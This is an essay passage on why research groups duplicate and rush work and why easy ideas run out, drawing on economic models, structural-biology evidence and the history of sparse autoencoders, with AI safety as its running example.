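Sharing a model can also lead separate research groups to the same result. On 23 July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two cryptographers at the University of California, submitted a proof in quantum cryptography. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither side knew about the other.

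The problem was unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that an eavesdropper cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is revealed. Earlier schemes either were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions. The new papers proved that an efficient scheme is possible without such assumptions, at least for a single bit sent once.

Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the central ideas. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches and corrected its course in between, while Ananth and Sahai ran it through a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier.

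The collision may have causes other than the shared model. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month, and scientists who heard the same talk were duplicating each other's work long before AI. Journalists are also more likely to notice collisions than the many cases where two groups use the same model and produce different results. But Ananth was not surprised, since everyone has access to the same model. He said that people who hear of an open problem now first check whether GPT can solve it. If that habit spreads, the number of groups working on a problem will be a poor guide to the number of different approaches.

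### Dividing the work among agents

Agents that can see one another's work may still repeat it. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of CORAL, an existing system in which agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a program that reads XML files, in assembly code. Two of them began from equivalent code, added the same feature two minutes apart and received the same score.

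Both agents noticed the overlap, and one filed its result as an independent confirmation. This was a weak check because the two changes were nearly identical. That agent then posted a note claiming the next feature. The other agent had last read the notes before the claim appeared, so it built that feature too, which made two duplicated pieces of work in 13 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues' own system has an "Advisor" agent that reads a summary of all results so far and gives each worker a specific experiment. To test the Advisor's value, they resumed runs from saved points and withheld its assignments. Average progress fell by 53% to 84% on the libexpat task and by 11% to 46% on a task to speed up code. In one case, the Advisor had proposed three different tasks, but without assignments all three workers chose the same one, and none improved the program.

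Each of those drops is an average over only three runs, and reflects the loss of the Advisor's good ideas as well as the extra duplication. The Advisor was cheap, at no more than 2.3% of the cost of running the models.

Agents can also spread out without a central planner. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), *AutoScientists*, agents form their own teams, criticise proposals before running them and keep a list of dead ends. They found seven improvements to a small language model's training in 93 experiments. A single agent that started from the same program and the same list of dead ends found none in 100 experiments, and never proposed the change that produced the first of those seven.

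Sharing results helped more on some tasks than on others. When Gao and colleagues made the agents work in isolation, the score on a task about communication between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435, but the score on a drug-safety task fell only from 0.867 to 0.853. Shared results can stop agents from repeating a failure, but they can also lead all the agents to follow the latest success, which may be part of what happened to Wen and colleagues' undirected team.

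Within one lab, assigning different directions is therefore an easy remedy. Nobody has the authority to do this across competing labs, and a safety team that keeps its unfinished work secret cannot even publicly claim the next problem. Labs that each use their own models may at least get different ideas from them. Zhang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each got good results running their systems on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but their scores do not measure whether the agents had different ideas.

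## Why researchers crowd onto the same problems and rush them

When researchers choose their own problems, too many can end up working on some and almost none on others, even if the total number of researchers is exactly right. Those working on the crowded problems also have a reason to publish before their work is ready.

### The common-pool mechanism

Suppose ten researchers choose between two problems, one worth 100 and the other worth 40. Each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, independently of the others. If *m* researchers work on a problem worth *V*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^*m*. If each is equally likely to collect the reward, each expects to receive *V*(1 − 0.7^*m*)/*m*.

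| Researchers on the two problems | Each expects, problem worth 100 | Each expects, problem worth 40 | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 9.7 | – | 97.2 |
| 9 and 1 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 108.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 114.6 |
| 7 and 3 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 118.0 |
| 6 and 4 | 14.7 | 7.6 | 118.6 |

When the ten researchers choose freely, nine work on the larger problem. Each of them expects 10.7 there and would expect only 10.2 after moving to the smaller one. The researcher working alone on the smaller problem expects 12.0 and would expect 9.7 after joining the other nine. So nobody moves, and the total is 108, whereas a split of six and four would be worth 118.6.

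The ninth researcher raises the chance of solving the larger problem from 94% to 96%, which adds 1.7 to the total. This researcher expects to gain 10.6, but the other 8.9 is a loss to the eight researchers who were already there. The same person would have added 8.4 to the total by working on the smaller problem.

Economists call this a common-pool problem and usually illustrate it with fishing. A skipper heads for the waters with the best average catch and ignores how much this reduces the catch of the boats already there. Nobody owns an open research problem, so researchers who join it likewise ignore what they take from those already working on it. If each problem had an owner who hired researchers at a wage of 4, one owner would hire six and the other four, which is the best split.

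In the basic race model, extra labs entered from outside, so the total number of labs could grow too large. In this model, the number of researchers is fixed, so each surplus researcher on one problem leaves another problem one researcher short.

The example also assumes that researchers can see what everyone else has chosen. If they cannot, the two problems look equally attractive only when each researcher picks the larger one with about 90% probability. The expected total then falls to about 106, and there is a 37% chance that nobody works on the smaller problem. Labs that keep their unfinished work secret are closer to this case.

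### Hot, easy and profitable problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, extended this reasoning to many open problems and a fixed number of researchers. They assumed that the winner of each race collects the full social value of the solution, so low pay for useful work could not explain the results. Too many researchers still chose "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return per researcher. A problem can be hot because its solution is valuable or because it is easy or cheap to solve.

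The earlier race formula shows how large the bias can be. Researchers keep switching problems until the expected prize, *Vh*/(*Nh* + *d*), is the same on every problem anyone works on, so *Nh* + *d* rises in proportion to *V*. The best allocation instead equalises the value one more researcher would add, roughly *Vhd*/(*Nh* + *d*)², so *Nh* + *d* rises only with the square root of *V*. If one problem is worth four times as much as another, its *Nh* + *d* should be twice as large, but when researchers choose freely, it is four times as large.

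Competition also uses up the best problems too soon. In one of Hopenhayn and Squintani's examples, two researchers face problems worth 3 and 1. One person working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a given period, and two people working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. Over a single period, they produce 1.5 on average whether they split up or both work on the problem worth 3.

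Over two periods, splitting up is slightly better (2.55 against 2.50), because the better problem is more likely to remain unsolved so that both researchers can work on it later. But if one researcher is already on the better problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both start on the better problem.

The size of the loss to society is much less certain. In a version of the model where researchers never switch problems, the best allocation was worth at most about 20% more than free choice, given one common pattern of invention values. In another version, new problems keep arriving and switching problems has a cost. With a distribution of invention values based on patent data, free choice delivered only 28% of the best allocation's value, and this share dropped towards 17% as the switching cost fell.

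Those figures are a weak guide to real losses, although the direction of the bias is more believable. In that version of the model, researchers eventually solve the same problems under either arrangement, so the whole loss is the cost of moving people when somebody else wins. The estimate falls to 17% as that cost approaches zero, then jumps to 100% at zero, where the loss disappears because everyone can work on the best problem and then go on to the next.

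Difficulty has a similar effect to value. Zeira (2011), in *Innovations, patent races and endogenous growth*, assumed that some innovations cost more to search for than others and that the search takes time. In the model, competition led to too much research on easy innovations and too little on difficult ones. Zeira also found that sharing risk might increase duplication, perhaps because the fear of ending up with nothing keeps some people out of a crowded race.

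A variation on the example shows why easy problems draw such crowds. Suppose both problems are worth 100, but an attempt succeeds half the time on the easy one and one time in ten on the hard one. When researchers choose freely, the split is again nine to one, with nine on the easy problem, for a total of 110. The best split is four on the easy problem and six on the hard one, for a total of 141. The last five researchers on the easy problem add little, because four already have a 94% chance of solving it.

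Researchers also prefer problems whose rewards they can keep. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and also work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the social value. Suppose the winner captures 10% of the value of the problem worth 100 and half the value of the problem worth 40, so that solving them earns 10 and 20. If each researcher has a 0.3 chance of solving the problem they choose, eight of the ten choose the problem worth 40. The expected social value is 88.7, compared with 116.5 if five worked on each problem.

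Patents do not solve this, because they give people rights over solutions and leave the problems open to everyone. Bryan and Lemus showed that a policy can get the direction of research right only if it accounts for inventions that nobody made. The right reward for an easy result depends on what its discoverer would have done instead, which neither patents nor ordinary prizes consider. In a version of their abstract quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they warn that such policies may do worse than leaving the market alone.

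The two models differ on whether crowding is wasteful in itself. Bryan and Lemus assumed that researchers can switch problems freely and do not duplicate one another's work. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that, on those assumptions, society should put everyone on the most valuable problem, so the bias in their own model may not arise. The disagreement is about whether ten people solve a problem ten times as fast as one. They do not if three of them are repeating a step that a fourth has finished and kept secret.

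### The case for competing for credit

Two philosophers of science have defended competition. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined scientists who could look for the structure of an important molecule in two ways, one more promising than the other. If they all cared only about finding the truth and each picked the more promising method, nobody would try the other one. Scientists who want credit have a reason to try it because fewer rivals are using it, so selfish motives can spread researchers across both methods.

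In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), Michael Strevens defended the *priority rule*, the norm that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. He compared it with a rule that would also reward later discoverers. Repeating a discovery adds little for society, so rewarding it would keep too many scientists in the weaker research programmes. Strevens argued that the priority rule sends more of them to the strongest programme while still leaving some in the others.

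The ten researchers illustrate Kitcher's point. If they ignored credit and all joined the more valuable problem, the total would be 97.2. Competition raises it to 108, about halfway to the best possible total of 118.6. The philosophers and the economists can both be right, because the philosophers compared competition with everyone making the same choice, while the economists compared it with an ideal planner.

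Kitcher's mechanism works only if scientists can judge how crowded and how promising each option is. It also leaves some crowding in place, as Dasgupta and Maskin found when they studied rivals choosing between approaches to one problem. The mechanism implies that AI safety researchers who work on whatever seems most important, with no thought for credit, could crowd onto the same problems more than researchers who seek credit.

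### How competition affects quality in structural biology

Racing for credit also affects how carefully researchers work, but economists can rarely measure this because most fields have no objective way to grade research. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, is an exception. Its researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks every structure with the same software.

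In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether the most important projects are also the most rushed. They measured a structure's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a protein as competitive if separate teams were working on the same or nearly the same structure at the same time.

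They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. They measured quality by combining three technical scores, including how finely the data resolved the protein and how well the proposed model fitted the data. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so researchers cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were in a race about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the less important ones. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same head researcher also did lower-quality work on more important proteins, so the pattern is not only due to careless researchers choosing famous projects.

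The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for size and complexity reduced the gap by only about 10%, but these measures could miss some of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These scientists depended less on being first. Only 19% of their structures had an accompanying publication, compared with 83% for other researchers.

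The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins, while everyone else spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' work also fell as importance rose, but less than half as steeply as everyone else's. By comparing the two, Hill and Stein estimated that competition shortened work on important proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. These estimates could be too low if the structural-genomics groups also felt some competition. Those groups also tended to work on simpler and less studied proteins, so the comparison is not as clean as an experiment.

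Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with imaginary projects. They asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those told of a rival planned to take 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. They may have expected to save most of the time by working harder or attempting less, or they may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners. In a survey of 8,237 researchers, competition also shortened the planned time in every field tested and reduced quality checks in most of them.

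### What the rushed work cost

Whether rushing is wasteful depends on how easily someone else can improve the result. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published early with half the species, another scientist could have added the rest without repeating any of his work. Improving a poor protein structure, by contrast, usually means growing new crystals and starting again.

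Later teams eventually closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing, though the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. To estimate the cost of the repeated work, Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on the definition, and multiplied by $80,000 to $160,000 each. The total since the archive opened in 1971 was $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, compared with about $3 billion for the Human Genome Project.

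Hill and Stein offered this range only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The top is hard to defend as a cost of racing because it includes repeats that did not improve quality. The bottom includes only repeats that fully closed the quality gap, but it rests on the assumption that none of them would have been needed if the first team had taken its time. The range also leaves out delays to later research, such as drug design, which often needs high-quality structures.

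Structural biologists once had an informal remedy. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. This in effect gave the team a temporary right to the problem, which Hopenhayn and Squintani found missing elsewhere. Rivals could still compete to grow the crystals, where success was uncertain, but the winner could then build a model of the protein's structure without hurrying. The custom broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures fell.

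### What second place is worth

Researchers have reason to rush only if they lose something by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates that loss from 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished and deposited their work before either could see the other's. The losing papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but they received 21% fewer citations.

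A loser in these races therefore still got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, while a winner-take-all model assumes it gets none. Most of the citation penalty came from publishing in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was 4%. The effect on careers could last longer, as scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices received 34% fewer.

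Researchers greatly overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had submitted a paper. On average, the biologists put their chance of being scooped before publication at 27% and expected to lose 59% of their citations if it happened. The measured figures were 3% and 21%.

This difference could change whether a race draws too much effort or too little. In Doraszelski's model of two firms, effort went from too much to too little once the loser got more than about 52% of what the winner got. Structural biologists expect a loser to get 41% as many citations as the winner, which would make them try too hard, but the true figure is 79%, which would make them try too little if they expected it. Citations are a rough substitute for the prize in that model, and the 52% threshold depends on the model's other numbers. Still, researchers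 act on the penalty they expect, so publishing accurate figures might reduce rushing without changing the rewards.

A team's reputation also affects how much credit it gets for winning. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65% of their combined citations, while a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the loser. A small academic group that races a famous AI lab may therefore gain little even by finishing first, and has more reason to choose another problem.

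### What carries over to AI safety

Hill and Stein's model predicts rushed, low-quality work on important problems only when researchers agree on which problems matter, lose something by coming second, and would do better work with more time. AI safety has no equivalent of a catalogue of unsolved proteins, and its researchers often disagree about what matters, which should limit crowding. But priority lists such as the Singapore Consensus and calls for proposals from large funders can increase agreement. A list meant to draw people to neglected topics could draw too many of them to whichever topic looks easiest.

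Credit matters in AI safety too, because researchers build reputations through public results, and a prominent paper can lead to a job or a grant. They also publish quickly, often posting a paper or blog post before formal review. Structural biologists, by contrast, rarely circulate results early, and their deposited structures usually stay hidden for two to six months, long enough for another team to finish the same work without knowing it has already been done.

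Early posting should reduce that kind of duplication. Structural biologists who lost a race before depositing their own results tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, which made their papers less like the winner's. An AI safety team that sees a rival's preprint can do the same, for example by testing the rival's method on a different model.

On the other hand, a team that can publish at any time can also rush, and nobody outside the team has to agree that the work is ready. The citation penalty could be smaller where journals matter less, or larger if most readers notice only the first announcement.

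AI safety also lacks a standard measure of quality like the Protein Data Bank's, which let structural biologists identify poor structures and replace them. No single score shows whether a method for detecting deception will work on a new model, so a hurried result may go uncorrected for longer. Corrections may at least be easier when researchers share their code and data, because adding examples to a published test is more like adding birds to Sibley's survey than growing new crystals. But if the flaw is in an expensive training run, the next team may have to start again.

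Frontier labs also have commercial reasons to hurry that protein researchers mostly lack. A safety team may need a result before a product launch even if no rival is working on the same problem, and sharing credit more evenly would not remove that deadline. A lab can also profit from a method it never publishes, which leaves its rivals to repeat the work. Government institutes may most resemble the structural-genomics groups, since they have a public mission and no product to launch. They could take their time over important problems that others rush, if their funders do not judge them by how often they publish first.

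## Why easy ideas run out

Research can become less productive even when nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems in a field first, so later results take more effort. Economists call this fall in research output per unit of effort *fishing out*.

### The idea production function

Growth economists, who study why economies get richer over the long run, often describe research with one equation:

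new ideas per year = δ*S*^λ*A*^φ

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the stock of ideas already found, and δ is a constant that sets overall productivity. The exponent λ represents the effect of more people doing research at the same time, and φ represents the effect of accumulating discoveries.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce. When λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is duplicated, either by accident or because researchers are racing each other. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases output by 68% (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68), so output per researcher falls by 16%.

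The last researcher to join adds λ times the average researcher's output, or 75% in this example. So λ summarizes the crowding described in the previous section as a single number, but it doesn't show which problems are crowded.

Two opposing forces determine φ. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, which raises φ. For example, one team's published dataset can save the next team from collecting its own. Fishing out lowers φ. If the forces cancel out, φ is 0 and a team of fixed size finds the same number of ideas every year. If φ is −0.5, a fourfold increase in the stock of ideas cuts the team's output in half, and if φ is 0.5, it doubles the output.

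The economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990 that φ equals 1, so in his model a fixed number of researchers can increase the stock of ideas by the same percentage every year. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the United States had added a great many researchers without growing any faster. He proposed a φ below 1, so steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers. With λ = 0.75, for example, keeping the stock of ideas growing by 3% a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 2% a year if φ = 0.5, and by 6% if φ = −0.5.

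### Why improvements become rarer

The equation describes a decline without explaining it. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) offered an explanation for why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, each new idea is a random draw that matters only if it beats the best technique so far.

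Suppose a team tries out ideas for detecting lies in random order. The first idea is automatically the best so far. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The thousandth idea is as good as the first on average, but it has to beat all 999 ideas before it. These odds hold for any range of quality, as long as the range stays the same and no two ideas are equally good. Out of 1,000 ideas, about seven or eight will set a new record, and about three of those will be among the first ten.

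*Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, works out the case in which the quality of new ideas follows a Pareto distribution, where most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely good. If the worst possible idea has quality *X* and the best so far has quality *B*, a new idea beats the best with probability (*X*/*B*)^θ, where a higher θ means that very good ideas are rarer. With θ = 3, every doubling of *B* makes improvements eight times rarer. A lab that tests 100 ideas a year would find 12.5 improvements a year when *B* is twice *X*, but only about one every five years when *B* is eight times *X*. Each improvement would still be 50% better than the previous best on average, however high *B* is.

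This decline follows from the assumption that researchers keep drawing ideas from the same distribution. In reality, they learn which ideas are not worth trying. The lecture note shows that improvements keep arriving at a constant rate if the worst draw improves in step with the best technique. Kortum's own model also allows research to improve the distribution, so how fast ideas run out depends on how much researchers learn about where to look.

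Another economist, Benjamin Jones, gave a rival explanation in "The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man" (2009). Good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but researchers must learn more to reach them. They respond by training for longer or specialising more narrowly, and specialists have to work in larger teams. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite his finding that as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams.

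Longer training and larger teams can greatly reduce output per researcher. A researcher who trains for five years of a 40-year career has 35 years left for research, while one who trains for 15 years has 25. If each project also needs three specialists where one person used to be enough, output per researcher falls by about three-quarters, even though ideas are no scarcer.

The two explanations have different remedies. Better textbooks, or software that reduces the training newcomers need, would ease the burden of knowledge but would not help a field that has used up its good ideas. The burden should be light in a young field with a short literature. If output per researcher falls there, fishing out or crowding is the more likely cause.

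### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known measurements of research productivity are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a useful quantity, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working to increase it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

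The leading example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 7% a year.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes the paper's conclusion, summarises some of the other results. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown by a factor of 20 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues found that effort also outpaced results in medicine, measured by new drugs and by the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer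 and heart disease, although the productivity of cancer research rose for a while before it fell.

Chips look like one of the worst cases in these figures because they improved so quickly. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors per chip doubled more than 21 times, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by only about 14%. Crop yields have not doubled once since 1969, and at the rates in the data, a full doubling would come with an 8- to 40-fold rise in research effort. Ideas for better crops therefore ran out much faster relative to the progress made, even though the yearly declines look similar.

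Duplication may also explain some of the decline. Bloom and colleagues' basic measure treats output as proportional to the number of researchers, which means setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers would cut output per researcher roughly in half through duplication alone. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge would then need to account for a ninefold decline in chip research instead of an 18-fold one.

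### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Suppose ten researchers find ten ideas a year. A stock of 100 ideas then grows by 10% a year, and a stock of 1,000 grows by 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has fallen to a tenth, yet each researcher still finds one idea a year. In chip research, each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as each researcher in 1971.

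The right benchmark depends on the goal of the research. If each advance in AI safety halves the rate at which models deceive their users, percentage change is a natural measure. If a field has a list of separate problems to solve before a deadline, the number solved per year matters more, and a constant number per researcher does not indicate decline.

Fort and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues never counted ideas but inferred their flow from growth, so anything else that slowed growth would look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a better seed that farmers do not buy because they have not heard of it or think it too risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

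Fort and colleagues counted ideas more directly by matching American patents to nearly all private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period, but fell among publicly traded firms, the group that many earlier studies relied on. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% at the start of the period and 39% near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but growth from other sources slowed.

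More patents could mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to an essay in Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977, and growth is slow mainly because of markets in which the most productive firms no longer gain customers from weaker ones.

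Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might be the ones that have become harder to find and matter more for growth. Their firm-level figures also cannot show how much research is duplicated, because if a firm spends more and beats a rival to a patent, the firm's records show its gain but not the rival's loss. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for chips, because transistor density directly measures what engineers achieved.

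The dispute matters for measuring safety research. If labs published better methods for monitoring AI agents but did not use them, accidents might stay as common as before. Anyone who measured the research by the number of accidents would wrongly conclude that it had stalled.

Output per researcher can also fall because of a change in who does research. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, in which average productivity falls for a time because a growing research sector draws in people who are less suited to it. A field that doubles its staff in two years could therefore seem to be running out of ideas when its new hires are just less suited to the work.

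Another objection is that researchers leave exhausted fields for new ones. The patent data show a large shift of this kind. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66%. Studies of chips or maize would miss ideas from the new fields. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy include the new fields' contribution to growth, and they also show a fall in research productivity.

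Those figures have the opposite weakness. In models by the economists Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, a larger economy spreads its researchers over more kinds of product, so total growth may not speed up even if research on each product is as productive as ever. The studies of single fields help answer this because they show effort on the same product rising many times over without faster progress. The evidence for a decline in research productivity is stronger when both kinds of study agree, although neither settles what counts as an idea.

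The blog post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. It points out that growth has sped up over most of history, so the second effect has usually been larger. That is reassuring for civilisation as a whole, but much less so for a small field that needs results within a few years.

### A field with thirty problems

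A hypothetical subfield of AI safety has 30 open problems. Ten take one researcher-month each, ten take ten researcher-months each and ten take a hundred each. Ten researchers start with the easiest problems, share the work perfectly and never duplicate it.

| Problems | Work on all ten | Time for ten researchers | Problems solved per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 researcher-months | 1 month | 12 |
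| Medium | 100 researcher-months | 10 months | 1.2 |
| Hard | 1,000 researcher-months | 8 years 4 months | 0.12 |

After 11 months the group has solved two-thirds of the problems but done only a tenth of the work. A funder who expected the early pace to continue would be disappointed, although the researchers are as capable as before. Keeping up the first month's pace on the hard problems would take 1,000 researchers.

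Now suppose a new tool cuts the work needed for each hard problem from a hundred researcher-months to one, perhaps by automating the slow work of tracing how a model reaches its answers. Output per researcher returns to 12 a year. If the tool takes 50 researcher-months to build, then building it and solving all the hard problems takes 60 researcher-months instead of 1,000. But the ten researchers solve nothing from the list during the five months they spend building it. Someone who judges the field by results per year might cut its funding just before it recovers.

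Zeira builds a similar reset into his growth model, where the remaining innovations become easier in each new period as knowledge accumulates. He gives the example of the internal combustion engine, which inventors could not have made at the same time as the steam engine because they first needed years of experience. Waiting can therefore replace some research effort, because a smaller team can later solve a problem that would take a large team now. Waiting helps little if the result is needed before a deadline.

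### Why the easiest problems attract the most duplication

Researchers crowd onto easy problems because the untouched ones are harder. If every open problem were equally hard, a newcomer could always choose an untouched one instead of joining a race.

Zeira's model predicts how many teams enter these races. Suppose that every solution brings the same reward, just enough to pay for a hundred researcher-months of work, and that teams work on all 30 problems at once. Researchers keep joining until they expect to earn the same on every problem. The number of teams on a problem is then the work needed for the hardest problem worth attempting divided by the work needed for the problem in question. One team works on each hard problem, ten on each medium problem and a hundred on each easy one.

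Every problem therefore gets a hundred researcher-months of work, whatever its difficulty. The field uses 3,000 researcher-months on work that needs only 1,110. On the easy problems, 99% of the effort is duplication. Doubling every reward would double the number of researchers, but they would solve nothing new because the list has no further problems. Zeira finds a milder version of this in a whole economy, where extra researchers increasingly join existing races and add fewer and fewer innovations.

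The model exaggerates the waste in real research, since it assumes any one team is certain to succeed. Still, early entrants tend to race for the results that would have come soonest without them. If ten researchers work separately on an easy problem and each would take a month on average, the first solution arrives after about three days. If the winner had been working on something else, the other nine would have found it about eight hours later. But if the only team on a hard problem leaves, the problem stays unsolved until another team takes it up. A new tool can also restart the race by turning hard problems into easy ones that many teams can attempt.

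Duplication can even hide fishing out. In Zeira's version of the 30 problems, researchers working on the easy problems solve an average of 0.12 problems a year each, the same as those working on the hard ones. The easy problems could all run out without lowering output per researcher, because duplicated work had already cancelled the advantage of their being easy. In a field that fills up gradually, output per researcher could instead fall while plenty of easy problems remained, because more teams were working on each one. Telling whether a field is running out of easy ideas therefore requires knowing how many teams worked on each result, as well as how many results each researcher produced.

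## Whether the easy results are running out in alignment research

Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make models behave as people intend, has no measure like transistor counts or crop yields for tracking its productivity. So evidence on whether the easy results are running out has to come from the history of particular subfields.

If easy results are running out, a comparable result should take more work than it did a few years ago. New methods should also improve on old ones by smaller amounts, more projects should end in negative results, and researchers should start to leave the field. Rising effort per result is the most direct of these signs but the hardest to measure, since labs rarely publish how many hours a paper took.

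The other signs can appear in a field with plenty of good ideas left. Suppose a test of honesty has a maximum score of 100, and each new method removes half of the remaining errors. Scores rise from 60 to 80, 90 and 95. The gains shrink from 20 points to 5 because fewer errors remain, although each method is as big an advance as the last. Researchers may also leave a topic because a newer one gets more attention.

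A method that never worked can also look like one whose easy results have all been found. Suppose a new lie detector scores 80, and the first papers compare it with a simple alternative that scores 70. Then somebody tunes the alternative properly and it scores 85. The new method has gone from 10 points ahead to 5 points behind, so people stop working on it even though they haven't run out of ideas.

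### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, have shown several of these signs within four years. A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every word or word fragment the model processes. Researchers hoped to understand models by finding what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

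In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation for why one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts in "Toy Models of Superposition". A network can represent more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if their activations are (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. The first neuron takes part in all three, so it seems to have no single meaning. Anyone who knows the combinations can still tell which feature is present, as long as only one is active at a time.

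A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find these combinations. It rewrites a layer's activations, *x*, as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a fixed direction, the combination of neurons for one feature. Each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current word, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that the few active features will each mean something a person can recognise.

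### Two teams, one method

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early test of the idea in 2022, as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered almost all of the features, which slightly surprised them. Their results on a small language model were much less clear, but they published anyway so that others could build on the work in parallel. They already knew of a couple of other researchers working on the problem.

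In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion data points, and argued that the typical feature was far easier to interpret than a neuron. Shortly before, Cunningham and colleagues had independently released a paper that used the same method on publicly available models and a different part of the network.

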